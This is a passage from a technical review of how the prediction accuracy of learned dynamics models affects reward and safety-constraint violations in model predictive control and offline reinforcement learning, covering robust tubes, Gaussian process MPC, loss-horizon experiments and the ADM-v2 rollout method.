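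A small example shows how much caution this can add. Let x(t+1) = m·x(t) + u(t), with m constant but known only to lie between 0.8 and 1. The state starts at 10, the planned inputs are −18 and 17.5, and the state must not exceed 10.5. After one step the state lies between −10 and −8. After two steps the tube spans 7.5 to 11.1, which exceeds the limit, so the planner rejects the plan. But any fixed value of m leads to a state between 9.4 and 9.5. The tube is wider because it includes impossible cases in which m changes between steps, such as from 1 to 0.8. A direct two-step model predicts the second state without an intermediate set, and if the data bound its error at 0.3, the planner can accept the plan.

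Köhler and colleagues cite a proof that, when noise is bounded, error bounds are less conservative for direct models than for a recursive model. But the region for a direct model has to cover more parameters. With four state variables and one input, the direct predictor for step ten alone has 56 parameters, compared with 20 for the one-step model, which raises r from 5.6 to 8.6 at δ = 95%. Computing the region also requires noise statistics that are rarely known exactly. Köhler and colleagues do not compare the two approaches numerically and list this comparison as an open issue.

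*Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Yin, Iannelli and Smith, 2023) develops a similar tightening for predictors built directly from recorded data, and reports satisfactory control cost and constraint satisfaction in numerical tests.

### Keeping a safe plan available

Less caution within a single plan does not guarantee better behaviour over time, because the planner replans. With a recursive model and a suitable tube, the rest of an accepted plan remains acceptable at the next step. Direct models do not guarantee this, because applying the two-step predictor twice generally gives a different answer from the four-step predictor. The planner can therefore accept a plan, then reject the rest of it one step later, and may be left with no acceptable plan.

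One solution is to replan less often. In *Homothetic tube model predictive control with multi-step predictors*, Saccani, Ferrari-Trecate and colleagues (2023) apply a whole block of inputs before planning again. They prove that the constraints hold at every step if the first planning problem has a solution, and their method is less conservative than existing ones in simulation. The proof assumes a linear system, bounded disturbances and a known set that contains the true parameters.

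The planner in *Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (Steffen and Cannon, 2026) replans at every step and reuses old predictions. Suppose the plan made at step 10 came with a set, inside the limits, that must contain the state at step 14. At step 11, the three-step predictor produces a new set for step 14, which crosses a limit. The old set is still valid if the agent continues with the old plan, so the planner can use it in place of the new one. If the end of the plan causes the problem, the planner shortens its horizon. Steffen and Cannon prove that if the first plan is acceptable, the planner will have an acceptable plan at every later step and never break the limits.

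The simulation doubled the error sets for predictions three and four steps ahead. At the first two replanning steps, the planner found an acceptable plan only by using substitution. It needed no substitutions after that.

The guarantee requires a bound on the worst prediction error over all allowed states and inputs. Steffen and Cannon calculated this bound from the true equations of the simulated system. They note that a bound estimated from a finite sample is only approximate.

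### Gaussian process predictive control

A guarantee of this kind can also come from chaining a one-step model instead of predicting directly, as Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues show in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a rough known model and learn its error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted error μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. They assume that the true error lies within β·σ of μ with high probability.

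The planner encloses the possible next states in an ellipsoid, then computes another ellipsoid that contains every state reachable from the first, and so on. Each ellipsoid allows for statistical uncertainty and for the error of approximating nonlinear dynamics as linear. All the ellipsoids must lie within the limits, and the last must lie in a safe region, where a backup controller can keep the system within those limits. If the planner finds no new plan, the agent finishes the old one and switches to the backup controller. Koller and colleagues prove that an agent starting in the safe region never violates a limit, with probability at least 1 − δ.

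The assumptions are strong. The true system must be deterministic, and the backup controller and its safe region must be known in advance. The width of the confidence interval comes from

β = B + 4λ·√( γ + 1 + ln(1/δ) ),

where λ describes the measurement noise and γ the amount of information the data can provide. B is an upper bound on the complexity of the unknown error function, in a sense defined by the Gaussian process. If the designer sets B too low, the ellipsoids may be too small and the guarantee no longer holds. Koller and colleagues state that such confidence intervals are impossible for arbitrary functions.

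The method also plans two trajectories at once that share the same first action. The safety trajectory uses the cautious ellipsoids, while the performance trajectory can use a less conservative model and look further ahead. Accurate predictions over the longer trajectory improve task performance, but the safety proof does not depend on them.

### What carries over to neural networks

As in the margin argument, these designs are safe because the bound on the error is valid, and a smaller error mainly reduces the caution required. Consistent with this, larger error sets in Steffen and Cannon's simulation left fewer acceptable plans but did not lead to violations.

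Neural networks rarely come with such bounds. The formula for direct linear models does not apply to them because their predictions are not linear in their weights. Also, no finite test covers every state and action. Some safety filters build tubes from the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks, but the networks can make similar predictions that are all wrong.

Testing provides a weaker guarantee. If 3,000 randomly chosen test rollouts all stay within an error bound, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of rollouts from the same source exceed it. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes 1,000 independent plans in an episode has a 63% chance of exceeding the bound at least once. Not every error above the bound causes a violation, but model exploitation can make large errors more common than they were in the test.

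Without a valid bound, accuracy can affect safety directly, and the effect depends on how the designer sets the margin. Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the planner always aims exactly one margin inside the limit, and the margin is twice the standard deviation of the error on held-out data. In this example, the new model is more accurate both on held-out data and on the plans the agent executes.

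| Model | Held-out error | Error on executed plans | Margin | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.3% |
| New, margin recalculated | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 10.6% |
| New, old margin kept | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.6% |

Recalculating the margin more than quadruples the violation rate, because the held-out error fell more than the error on executed plans. With the old margin, the same gain in accuracy reduces violations. Reports of experiments comparing neural network models therefore have to state how each margin was set, because otherwise the violation counts cannot be attributed to the models.

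## DeepMind Control Suite: training horizon, ensemble size and reward

For neural networks, only experiments can show how the training loss affects an agent's behaviour. The most systematic early study, *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021), varied the loss horizon, the ensemble size and several other design choices, and measured both prediction error and reward. Its tasks have no safety limits and it measured no safety cost, so the results are only indirect evidence about constraint violations.

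### Five tasks and a fixed planner

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated control tasks. Lutter and colleagues chose five of them:

- Cartpole: swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it.
- Finger: spin a hinged object with a robot finger.
- Ball in cup: catch a ball that hangs from the cup on a string.
- Walker: make a two-legged robot walk.
- Humanoid: make a human-shaped robot stand.

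The dataset for each task contains 500 episodes, recorded using five snapshots of a policy from different stages of its training, so the behaviour ranges from random to optimal. Every model for a task was trained on the same episodes, so none could benefit from collecting better data.

The planner, a version of the cross-entropy method, sampled 200 or 500 action sequences each time it replanned. Lutter and colleagues tuned its settings on the true simulator, then kept them fixed for all learned models. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and scaled the reward so that a perfect episode scores 1,000. Prediction error was the mean squared error over 0.5 seconds of held-out trajectories, relative to the variance of the data.

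With a fixed planner, no model benefits from special tuning, but the best planning horizon for a perfect model may be too long for a learned one. In *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019), where a robot hand had to rotate two balls, a short planning horizon made the planner greedy and a long one allowed errors to compound. Chua and colleagues found that long planning horizons hurt deterministic models more than probabilistic ones on a simulated running task. Some of the models in the Control Suite study might therefore have achieved higher reward with a shorter planning horizon.

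### Lower error and lower reward

Prediction error kept falling as the loss horizon grew, but reward peaked at a horizon of about three to five steps. At very long horizons, reward dropped on the finger and ball-in-cup tasks.

Lutter and colleagues are not consistent about the best value. The caption to their plots reports an improvement for loss horizons of up to 5 steps and a decline after that. In the text, horizons of up to 10 steps still beat one-step training, and 3 to 5 steps work best on every task. Yet their final settings, which they chose by random search for the highest reward, include a loss horizon of 20 for cartpole:

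| Task | Planning horizon | Loss horizon in the final settings |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 125 steps (1.25 s) | 20 steps |
| Finger | 25 steps (0.25 s) | 5 steps |
| Ball in cup | 19 steps (0.75 s) | 3 steps |
| Walker | 50 steps (0.50 s) | 5 steps |
| Humanoid | 50 steps (0.50 s) | 5 steps |

The random search also varied network size and learning rate, so 20 steps may be best only in combination with certain other settings. In all three versions, the best loss horizon is much shorter than the planning horizon, and in the table it is between a tenth and a fifth as long.

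Very long loss horizons lowered the reward on finger and ball in cup, but these are also the tasks where multi-step training helped most. With one-step training, the planner did not reach a high reward on either. Multi-step training made little difference on cartpole and walker.

The drop on finger may have occurred because the error was averaged over 0.5 seconds, while the planner looked only 0.25 seconds ahead. A model could have become less accurate in the first half of that window but improved enough in the second to lower the average error, which would still harm planning. Lutter and colleagues do not report the error for each step, so their results cannot rule this out. The same explanation would not fit ball in cup, where the planner looked further ahead than the error window.

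In other runs, the loss horizon increased gradually during training. Longer horizons again tended to lower the error, but the rewards were no better than with a constant loss horizon and sometimes worse. On finger, increasing the horizon gradually to five steps gave about the same reward as one-step training, and far less than using five steps from the start.

### Ensemble size and the type of model

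For deterministic models, using an ensemble instead of a single network doubled the reward on ball in cup. On the other tasks, it increased the reward by up to 20%, which made little visible difference to the agent's performance. Stochastic models, which predict a mean and a variance, benefited more, improving significantly on every task except cartpole. Beyond five members, the gains were marginal for both types. The compute needed for training and planning grows in proportion to the number of members, and the study did not test whether one larger network using the same compute would do as well.

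The ensemble members all trained on the same data, unlike those of Chua and colleagues, and differed only in their starting weights and in the order and grouping of the examples. The planner averaged the reward over the members and did not penalise disagreement between them. Ensemble size could have a different effect on a planner that rejects plans when the members disagree.

Because these effects are so large, comparisons that change several things at once are hard to interpret. If a study compared a single network with one-step training to a five-member ensemble with multi-step training, and the ensemble got twice the reward on ball in cup, ensembling alone could account for the whole gain. The loss-horizon experiment in the Control Suite study avoids this problem because it uses deterministic ensembles throughout.

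Comparisons of stochastic and deterministic models can mislead in the same way. Lutter and colleagues found that stochastic ensembles beat deterministic ones when both were trained on one-step predictions, which agrees with Chua and colleagues. Deterministic ensembles trained with a multi-step loss did as well as the one-step stochastic ensembles or better. They did not try a stochastic model with a multi-step loss, because there is no exact formula for propagating the predicted variance through several nonlinear steps. The second comparison therefore changes both the model type and the loss.

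The same caution applies to the results from Lutter and colleagues that most favour multi-step training. When the planner replanned less often, and so relied on each prediction for longer, the deterministic ensembles kept their reward on walker and ball in cup, while the stochastic ensembles lost a lot of theirs. In a test that used models trained on walking data to make the walker run, the deterministic ensemble earned a reward of 504 and the stochastic one 301, compared with 590 for the true simulator. Better long-horizon accuracy may explain both results, but so may the absence of predicted noise.

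Prediction error does not capture such differences between models. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) compared four kinds of model on another humanoid task by training agents' policies on synthetic data from each. An ensemble of seven stochastic networks led to much higher returns than a single deterministic network, although the two had similar mean squared errors. The proposed explanation is that varied predictions smooth the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, so that small errors in the predicted state matter less. To test this, the study used a single deterministic network and smoothed the value function directly. This matched or beat the stochastic ensemble on five tasks, and on the humanoid it reached the same final return with about 60% as much real experience. The explanation concerns policies trained on synthetic data, so it does not directly apply to the Control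 Suite planner, which has no value function.

In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) also found no consistent difference between deterministic and stochastic ensembles for planning. The two studies share several authors, so their findings are not fully independent.

Byravan and colleagues also planned with the true simulator, which has no prediction error. A simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints still earned a reward of only 13 for walking forward, where near-optimal performance is about 480, because the planner could not find good actions by random sampling. On a simpler four-legged robot, planning earned 780 with the simulator and 280 with a learned model, so model accuracy mattered once the search could find good actions.

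### Plans that break the laws of physics

The predicted reward was often higher than the reward received when the planner used a learned model, but rarely when it used the simulator. Such overprediction is a sign of model exploitation, and Lutter and colleagues examined the plans for examples of it.

On ball in cup, a common failure was a plan to move the ball into the cup through the cup's solid bottom. The models predicted the collision correctly for recorded actions, but the planner found action sequences for which the predicted ball passed through. Lutter and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the planner exploiting the model near abrupt changes in the dynamics, rather than contact in general.

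None of the humanoid models was usable. Their rollouts diverged even for recorded actions, and the planner found actions that made the predicted body float in mid-air. The predicted reward was too high at almost every step. The humanoid therefore appears only in the first comparison.

The most striking mismatch between error and reward came from changing the time step. On ball in cup, the planner earned a high reward only with a time step of 0.04 to 0.05 seconds, even though the model's error was then about ten times that of a model with a 0.02-second step. Lutter and colleagues suggest that the ball's exact path after a collision doesn't matter for this task, as long as the model doesn't predict that it passes through the wall into the cup. The longer step also halves the number of predictions in a rollout, from about 38 to 19, so the two models differ in more than accuracy.

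Lutter and colleagues claim only that mean squared error is not enough to predict how well a planner will do, and explicitly do not suggest that a higher error is desirable. Within a single training run, reward rose as error fell. But when they compared finished models, error did not predict reward. Earlier work on objective mismatch had found the same problem with one-step likelihood.

### Later experiments on the loss horizon

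More recent studies plan from camera images towards a goal image, as in the PushT and Wall experiments described earlier. Their models predict a latent state, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. The studies measure whether the agent reaches the goal, not constraint violations.

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, found an even shorter optimum for models trained on simulated tasks, whose performance rose from a one-step to a two-step loss and then declined. On DROID, a dataset of recordings from real robot arms, a six-step loss worked best, but they tried nothing longer, so the optimum could be higher. The six-step loss also required a model that takes in more past frames, which may have helped by itself. The DROID score measures how closely the planned actions match the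 recorded ones, and no robot carried out the plans.

Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a model adds an error of at most δ at each step and multiplies any existing error by at most Λ. After H steps, its error is at most

δ · (1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^(H−1)).

According to Terver and colleagues, a longer loss horizon lowers Λ but raises δ. For example, a model with δ = 1 and Λ = 1.2 has a lower bound after 5 steps than one with δ = 1.5 and Λ = 1.1 (7.4 versus 9.2), but a higher bound after 20 steps (187 versus 86). This would explain why the best loss horizon varies between tasks. It can also explain why error and reward fall together, but only if the reward depends mainly on the early part of the rollout.

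In *Beyond a single latent space*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) varied the loss horizon on TwoRoom, a task in which the agent must pass through a door between two rooms. They measured how accurately the agent's position could be read from the predicted latent state. The error did not keep falling as the loss horizon grew.

| Loss horizon | Position error after 10 predicted steps | Success rate |
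|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 12.0 pixels | 32% |
| 5 steps | 5.7 pixels | 69% |
| 10 steps | 8.9 pixels | 37% |

Here accuracy and success rose and fell together. This may be partly because the task depends on position, whereas the error in the Control Suite study averages over all observed variables. The fall from 69% to 37% is surprisingly large, given that steps six to ten carried only about 8% of the weight in the ten-step loss. The results average over three seeds, which varied the test problems and the planner's search but not the trained model, so an unlucky training run could partly explain the fall.

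With a loss horizon of five, exponentially decaying step weights gave 69% success, compared with 54% for equal weights. Lutter and colleagues weighted all steps equally, and decaying weights might have shifted the peak they found.

The full system built by Zhao and colleagues also plans with macro-actions, which are learned summaries of several consecutive actions. In a separate test, a penalty that made these summaries easier to search raised the success rate from 81% to 93.5%, even though prediction error was higher after both one and six steps. Each model has its own latent space, so the two models' errors are not strictly comparable.

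*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that multi-step training is not enough on its own, because a planner can find shortcuts between latent states that no real sequence of actions could follow. The tunnelling ball is a similar case. Their method combines a multi-step loss with a network that learns whether one state can be reached from another in a given number of steps. Success on Wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%, but the comparison both changes the loss and adds the reachability network, so it does not show how much each contributed.

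### Errors that all plans share

A planner compares plans, so it can tolerate an error that affects all of them equally. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate this shared error from the rest. They reset the simulator to the same state, run many candidate plans from it, and compare the real endpoints z with the predicted endpoints p. The mean squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

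mean ‖p − z‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + mean ‖(p − p̄) − (z − z̄)‖².

The bars denote averages over the plans. The first part is the shared error, and the second is the error in the differences between plans.

Suppose a robot should move as far forward as possible and has two plans:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real endpoint | 40 cm | 60 cm | |
| Model C | 10 cm | 30 cm | 900 cm² |
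| Model D | 52 cm | 48 cm | 144 cm² |

Model C's predictions are 30 cm short for both plans, but its planner correctly picks plan 2. Model D has less than a sixth of the error, but its planner picks the wrong plan. Training that mainly reduces the error common to both plans can therefore lower the total error without improving the planner's choices.

On PushT, Min and colleagues found that a change in training lowered the total error at long horizons but increased the error in the differences between plans, relative to the size of those differences. Across four other types of model and four tasks, the error shared by all plans was the larger part of the total in 14 of 16 combinations. In six of those, correcting only the error in the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, although it left more total error. In a separate test with another model, however, correcting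 the shared error worked better on two tasks. Min and colleagues also tried six training objectives in 72 runs. Some reduced the error in the differences, but none showed a clear gain across tasks when the planner acted in the environment.

Where a model's errors occur can matter as much as their total size. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared two gridworld models whose multi-step errors differed by 1% and found planning success rates of 97% and 37%.

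### Is tunnelling a fair stand-in for a violation?

Planning a path through the bottom of a cup is a form of model exploitation, like planning a path through a wall, and either plan leads to a collision when the agent acts on it. If the safety limit forbids collisions, as with the vases and pillars in Safety Gym, this tunnelling is a good example of how a violation would happen.

The resemblance is weaker for limits that have no physical effect. A robot that enters a hazard circle in Safety Gym moves just as it would elsewhere, so the dynamics model has no abrupt change to learn, although the cost function changes abruptly at the circle's edge. An agent that has the circle's position and predicts its own movement well can predict the violation, even if its model handles contact badly.

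The planners also have different objectives. The Control Suite planner scored plans by their average reward over the ensemble, so a predicted collision counted against a plan only if it lowered that reward. A planner that uses the worst-case cost over the ensemble would reject a tunnelling plan if even one member predicted the collision.

Lutter and colleagues describe tunnelling from videos but do not count how often it happened, so their results do not show whether it became more or less common as the loss horizon grew, or whether it caused the drop in reward on ball in cup. To find out, they would have had to count, for each loss horizon, the collisions that the simulator registered but the model did not predict.

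Without such counts, a drop in reward is weak evidence about violations. Suppose the robot in the two-plan example must not go beyond 55 cm. Model C's planner picks plan 2, and the robot exceeds the limit by going to 60 cm. Model D's planner picks plan 1, and the robot stops safely at 40 cm. The model with the lower error now earns less reward but causes no violation. If the limit is 50 cm instead, Model D's planner rejects plan 1, picks plan 2 and crosses the limit too. The shared error often doesn't change how a planner ranks plans by reward, but it may determine whether the robot stays within a safety limit.

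## Offline learning: when better long rollouts raised returns and when they did not

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, without interacting with the environment during training. This suits tasks where trial and error is dangerous, but it makes the dynamics model more critical, because the agent cannot collect new data to correct the model's errors. A policy trained on long rollouts also learns largely from states the model predicted, so long-horizon accuracy should matter a great deal. The experiments below gave mixed results, and all of them measured return, not safety costs.

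### A multi-step loss on eight datasets

Benechehab and colleagues trained one network design with a one-step loss and with multi-step losses of 2, 3, 4 and 10 steps. Their eight datasets came from the simulated tasks Cartpole, Swimmer (a jointed snake that swims) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged cheetah that runs). They added sensor noise of 0 to 5% of the state range. The multi-step loss weighted each step β times as much as the step before. They tried ten values of β and kept the one with the best R2 in cross-validation.

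Over horizons of up to 50 steps, multi-step training clearly improved R2 on most of the noisy datasets, and on five of the eight the benefit grew with the noise. They also report scores averaged over horizons of up to 100 steps, of which these are a selection:

| Dataset | Noise | One-step loss | Two-step loss | Ten-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, random policy | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
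| Cartpole, random policy | 2% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Cartpole, mixed replay | 0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Cartpole, mixed replay | 1% | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 0 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 2% | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

At 100 steps, the link between noise and the gain from a multi-step loss is weaker. Among noise levels of 0, 1 and 2%, the best multi-step loss gave its largest gain at 0% on four of the eight datasets. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset, noise raised the one-step model's score from 0.52 to 0.72. Training on noisy inputs probably made the network less sensitive to small input errors during rollouts, which is also the aim of a multi-step loss.

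The ten-step loss is closer to the one-step loss than its name suggests. At every noise level, the best weights centred the loss between two and three steps ahead, on average across the datasets. Benechehab and colleagues conclude that the later steps regularise the one-step loss rather than replace it.

### Why sensor noise favours later observations

In the linear systems of Somalwar and colleagues, one-step training was the most efficient method when the model observed the full state. The noise in these systems disturbed the state itself, so it accumulated from step to step. Sensor noise does not accumulate, which reverses the ranking.

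Suppose that x(t+1) = m·x(t), that the starting state x is known, and that each later reading has independent noise with variance σ². One-step training estimates m as the next reading divided by x, and the variance of this estimate is σ²/x². The state two steps ahead is m²·x, which changes by 2mx for each unit change in m. If m is above 0.5, the second reading therefore responds more strongly to m than the first does, while its noise is the same. A loss that weights both steps equally has a variance of about

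σ² / ( x²·(1 + 4m²) ).

At m = 0.9 this is 24% of the one-step variance. Part of the improvement comes from using two readings. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, compared the equally weighted loss with one-step training on the average of two readings of the next state. Averaging halves the variance, but the two-step loss had even lower variance in the paper's simulations, with slightly more bias.

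### Returns on Cartpole

Benechehab and colleagues measured return on only one dataset, Cartpole's mixed replay, with no noise and with 1% noise. They trained a policy on 100-step rollouts that started from recorded states. When acting, the agent sampled 500 action sequences from this policy, rolled each out in the model for 20 steps and added an estimate of the reward after those steps. The agent was given the true reward function, so the model had to learn only the dynamics.

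Without noise, the agents with two-step and four-step losses got slightly higher returns than the one-step agent, but the ten-step agent did not. With 1% noise, all the agents got much lower returns, and none of the models selected for accuracy beat the one-step model. Yet the ten-step loss had raised R2 from 0.81 to 0.93 without noise and from 0.54 to 0.68 with noise.

A likely reason that better long-horizon accuracy did not raise returns is that R2 was measured on held-out trajectories from earlier policies. Nothing in the method discouraged the new policy from leaving the recorded data, so it could exploit model errors that the test did not cover. Rollout length does not explain the result, because the training rollouts were long enough for long-horizon accuracy to matter. The one-step agent also had room to improve, with a return near 700 where a successful policy earns more than 800.

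Benechehab and colleagues suggest this kind of mismatch as one explanation, along with the difficulty of optimising a multi-step loss and the large number of possible weightings. Difficult optimisation cannot be the whole explanation, because it should have lowered R2 as well.

Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of accuracy, because it changed only the loss and kept the network, data, reward function and agent the same. But changing the loss can affect the model's behavior away from the data as well as its accuracy on the data. The comparison covers a single task, so it shows that higher R2 need not raise return, but not how often this happens.

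### The February and August versions

The two versions report the same experiments but summarise them differently. In the February abstract, Benechehab and colleagues write that one-step models are strong baselines when the dynamics are deterministic, and that multi-step models "would be more advantageous in the presence of noise". In the August abstract, they say they were surprised that multi-step models did only marginally better than the baseline in offline learning, and only with short loss horizons.

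The February results do not support the stronger claim about return. There too, neither the models selected for R2 nor those with equal weights improved return under noise. The one exception was a ten-step model whose β was chosen to maximise return, which gave a "marginal improvement over the baseline model". The August paper no longer counts this as a gain and states that the ten-step models did not produce better agents, even with weights tuned on return.

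The exception is weak evidence for two further reasons. First, tuning on return requires running every candidate agent in the environment, which offline learning rules out, and it favours lucky results. Second, the selected β of 0.3 puts 70% of the ten-step model's loss weight on the first step and 91% on the first two, leaving 9% for the other eight.

Another result in the February version counts against selecting models by accuracy. Without noise, a ten-step model with equal weights led to a higher return than the ten-step model selected for R2, although both stayed below the one-step baseline. The search included equal weights, so the selected model was at least as accurate in cross-validation as the equal-weight model.

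Benechehab and colleagues also trained a stochastic model with a multi-step loss, a combination that Lutter and colleagues had left out. During training, they sampled each next state from the predicted distribution. The model learned to put more weight on the second step when the data were noisy, but it predicted poorly at longer horizons, and they suspect that it underestimated its own variance.

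### Direct prediction and better action selection

Asadi, Kim and colleagues had earlier obtained better results with a direct multi-step model in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019). The model makes every prediction in a rollout from the same real state, and the intermediate predictions serve only to choose the next action. Their agents kept collecting data as they learned, so the setting is not offline, but one of their tests controls the comparison well.

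Their theory compares two bounds on the error in a policy's predicted return over H steps. Let e(h) be the average error of the direct prediction h steps ahead, and L the most that the reward can change per unit change in the state. The bounds are:

- one-step model: L · [ (H−1) + (H−2) + … + 1 ] · e(1), if the one-step error is the same at every step
- direct model: L · [ e(1) + e(2) + … + e(H−1) ]

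For H = 8, the first bound is 28·L·e(1). The second is the same if the direct error grows in proportion to distance, but only 7·L·e(1) if the error does not grow. Direct prediction therefore has the better guarantee only if its error grows less than proportionally with distance. Neither bound is useful for a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, because L is infinite for such a cost.

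In the first experiments, an actor-critic agent used rollouts of up to eight steps to estimate the value of its actions on Cart Pole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). Over 100 runs per task, the direct model matched or exceeded the one-step model. It was also more accurate at longer horizons.

In the controlled test on Lunar Lander, Asadi and colleagues trained a network to estimate the future return of each action and saved 20 snapshots of it. They froze each snapshot, trained both kinds of model on as much data as the snapshot had seen, and let the agent look ahead with each model before acting. Looking ahead with the direct model raised return more than looking ahead with the other. The benefit was largest in the middle of training, because the early models were too poor to help and the later network chose well without them.

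Freezing the network rules out the explanation that a better agent had collected better data, but two others remain. First, the direct model has far more parameters. Second, the agent averaged H estimates of return, one from each depth of the lookahead. With the direct model, these estimates came from separately trained functions, whose errors may partly cancel as they do in an ensemble. An ensemble of one-step models with the same total size would have been a fair control.

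### Rollouts as long as an episode

Offline methods usually keep rollouts short, but *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) runs them for a full episode of 1,000 steps. Its model is the second version of the Any-step Dynamics Model (ADM), which Lin and others introduced in 2025. Both versions use a recurrent network to predict up to m steps ahead from a single starting state. The network updates an internal summary with each action. ADM feeds in the starting state again with every action, whereas ADM-v2 encodes that state once and then feeds in only the actions.

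After m steps, ADM-v2 encodes its own prediction and starts again. With m = 5, an episode requires about 200 restarts, rather than about 1,000 for a one-step model. The method runs m rollouts in parallel with staggered restarts, so every state has m predictions. It measures uncertainty by how much these predictions disagree, and subtracts a multiple of that disagreement from the reward to keep the policy where the model is reliable.

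Lin and colleagues derive a bound on the error in predicted return that resembles the one for Asadi's model. With a discount factor of 0.99 and m = 5, the part due to model error is smaller than for a one-step model if no direct error over one to five steps exceeds 4.9 times the one-step error. On almost all their datasets, they found a value of m that met the corresponding condition. But another part of the bound depends on how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and a more accurate model does not reduce it. With the same discount factor, this part alone exceeds the highest possible return once the two policies differ by 0.5% in total variation.

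The experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. In plots of the state error over 1,000 steps, ADM-v2 had the lowest error on most of the 12 datasets. Lin and colleagues do not tabulate this error, but they do tabulate a related one. They simulated whole episodes of several test policies in each model and measured the gap between predicted and real return, as a fraction of the range of returns. These are averages over the 12 datasets:

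| Model | Error in predicted return | Score with full-length rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent recurrent model | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| Ensemble of one-step models | 0.59 | 36.5 |
| Recurrent one-step model | 0.52 | 51.9 |
| ADM | 0.43 | 56.4 |
| ADM-v2 | 0.39 | 87.6 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, which is the clearest positive result in this section. The sizes of the differences do not match, however. From ADM to ADM-v2 the error falls by a tenth, while the score rises by more than half. On single datasets the link is looser still. Each cell gives the error and then the score:

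| Dataset | One-step ensemble | ADM | ADM-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.59 / 104 | 0.57 / 65 | 0.58 / 108 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.46 / −1 | 0.42 / 63 | 0.37 / 85 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.75 / 27 | 0.40 / 59 | 0.39 / 112 |
| Walker2d, medium replay | 0.68 / 11 | 0.37 / 26 | 0.37 / 106 |

On Walker2d's medium-replay dataset, ADM and ADM-v2 have the same error, but ADM-v2 scores four times as high. One reason may be that the error was measured on test policies, not the ones the agents went on to learn. Lin and colleagues also tracked predicted and real returns during learning on two of the datasets, including this one, and the predictions stayed close to the real returns only with ADM-v2. This comparison covers the policy being trained, so it can reveal model exploitation.

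The older models also perform better with short rollouts, which is how they are normally used. In that setting, ADM scored 81.0 and the ensemble of one-step models scored 70.3. The best earlier method, MOREC, scored 83.7 with short rollouts, about four points below ADM-v2. The gap was larger on NeoRL, a second collection of datasets for the same robots, where ADM-v2 scored 79.0 and its strongest competitor scored 70.3.

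### Accuracy or the uncertainty penalty?

ADM-v2 differs from ADM in more than accuracy. On Hopper, it has about 1.06 million parameters, compared with 0.78 million for ADM. Its uncertainty estimates also track actual model error more closely, with a correlation of 0.93 on Hopper's medium dataset, compared with 0.87 for ADM and 0.58 for the ensemble. Better uncertainty estimates could raise scores even if the predictions were no better, by helping the policy avoid states where the model is wrong.

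ADM and the recurrent one-step model are better matched because they have the same number of parameters and the same kind of recurrent network, although the one-step model also receives its own predicted states. On D4RL, ADM had lower error in predicted return and a slightly higher score than the one-step model, 56.4 against 51.9. On NeoRL, ADM scored lower, 47.8 against 58.1. Direct prediction alone therefore did not reliably raise returns.

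The penalty weight also had a large effect on the score. On Hopper's medium dataset, Lin and colleagues tested every model at each combination of nine rollout lengths and nine penalty weights. With ADM-v2 and full-length rollouts, the score was 52 at a weight of 0.1 and 108 at a weight of 20. The following table gives each model's best score over the nine weights.

| Model | 10-step rollouts | 100-step rollouts | 1,000-step rollouts |
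|---|---|---|---|
| One-step ensemble | 105 | 105 | 104 |
| Recurrent one-step model | 106 | 98 | 105 |
| ADM | 103 | 102 | 80 |
| ADM-v2 | 98 | 105 | 108 |

ADM-v2's best score rises steadily with rollout length, and Lin and colleagues read these results as evidence that only ADM-v2 benefits from long rollouts. But on this dataset, a strong penalty made up for most of the difference in accuracy. At the highest penalty weight, 50, the one-step ensemble scored about 104 at every rollout length from 10 steps to 1,000. At the same weight, the recurrent one-step model scored 105 with full-length rollouts, twice the 52 reported for it in the main comparison.

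Taking the best of nine results favors models whose scores vary a lot, and Hopper may be an easy case. Lin and colleagues also varied the rollout length on four datasets, and the other models fell furthest behind on Walker2d. They did not report results for a full grid of penalties on Walker2d, so a stronger penalty might not help the older models catch up there.

Their remaining ablations do not isolate the effect of accuracy either. Changing the encoder's depth, skip connections or layer normalisation moved the scores by at most five points, but they did not report the effect on prediction error. They also trained on smaller samples of the data. With 5% of it, ADM-v2 still scored 103 on Hopper's medium dataset, but its score on the medium-replay dataset fell from 107 to 13. A smaller sample makes the model less accurate and also covers fewer states, so the two effects cannot be separated.

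### Long rollouts without a penalty

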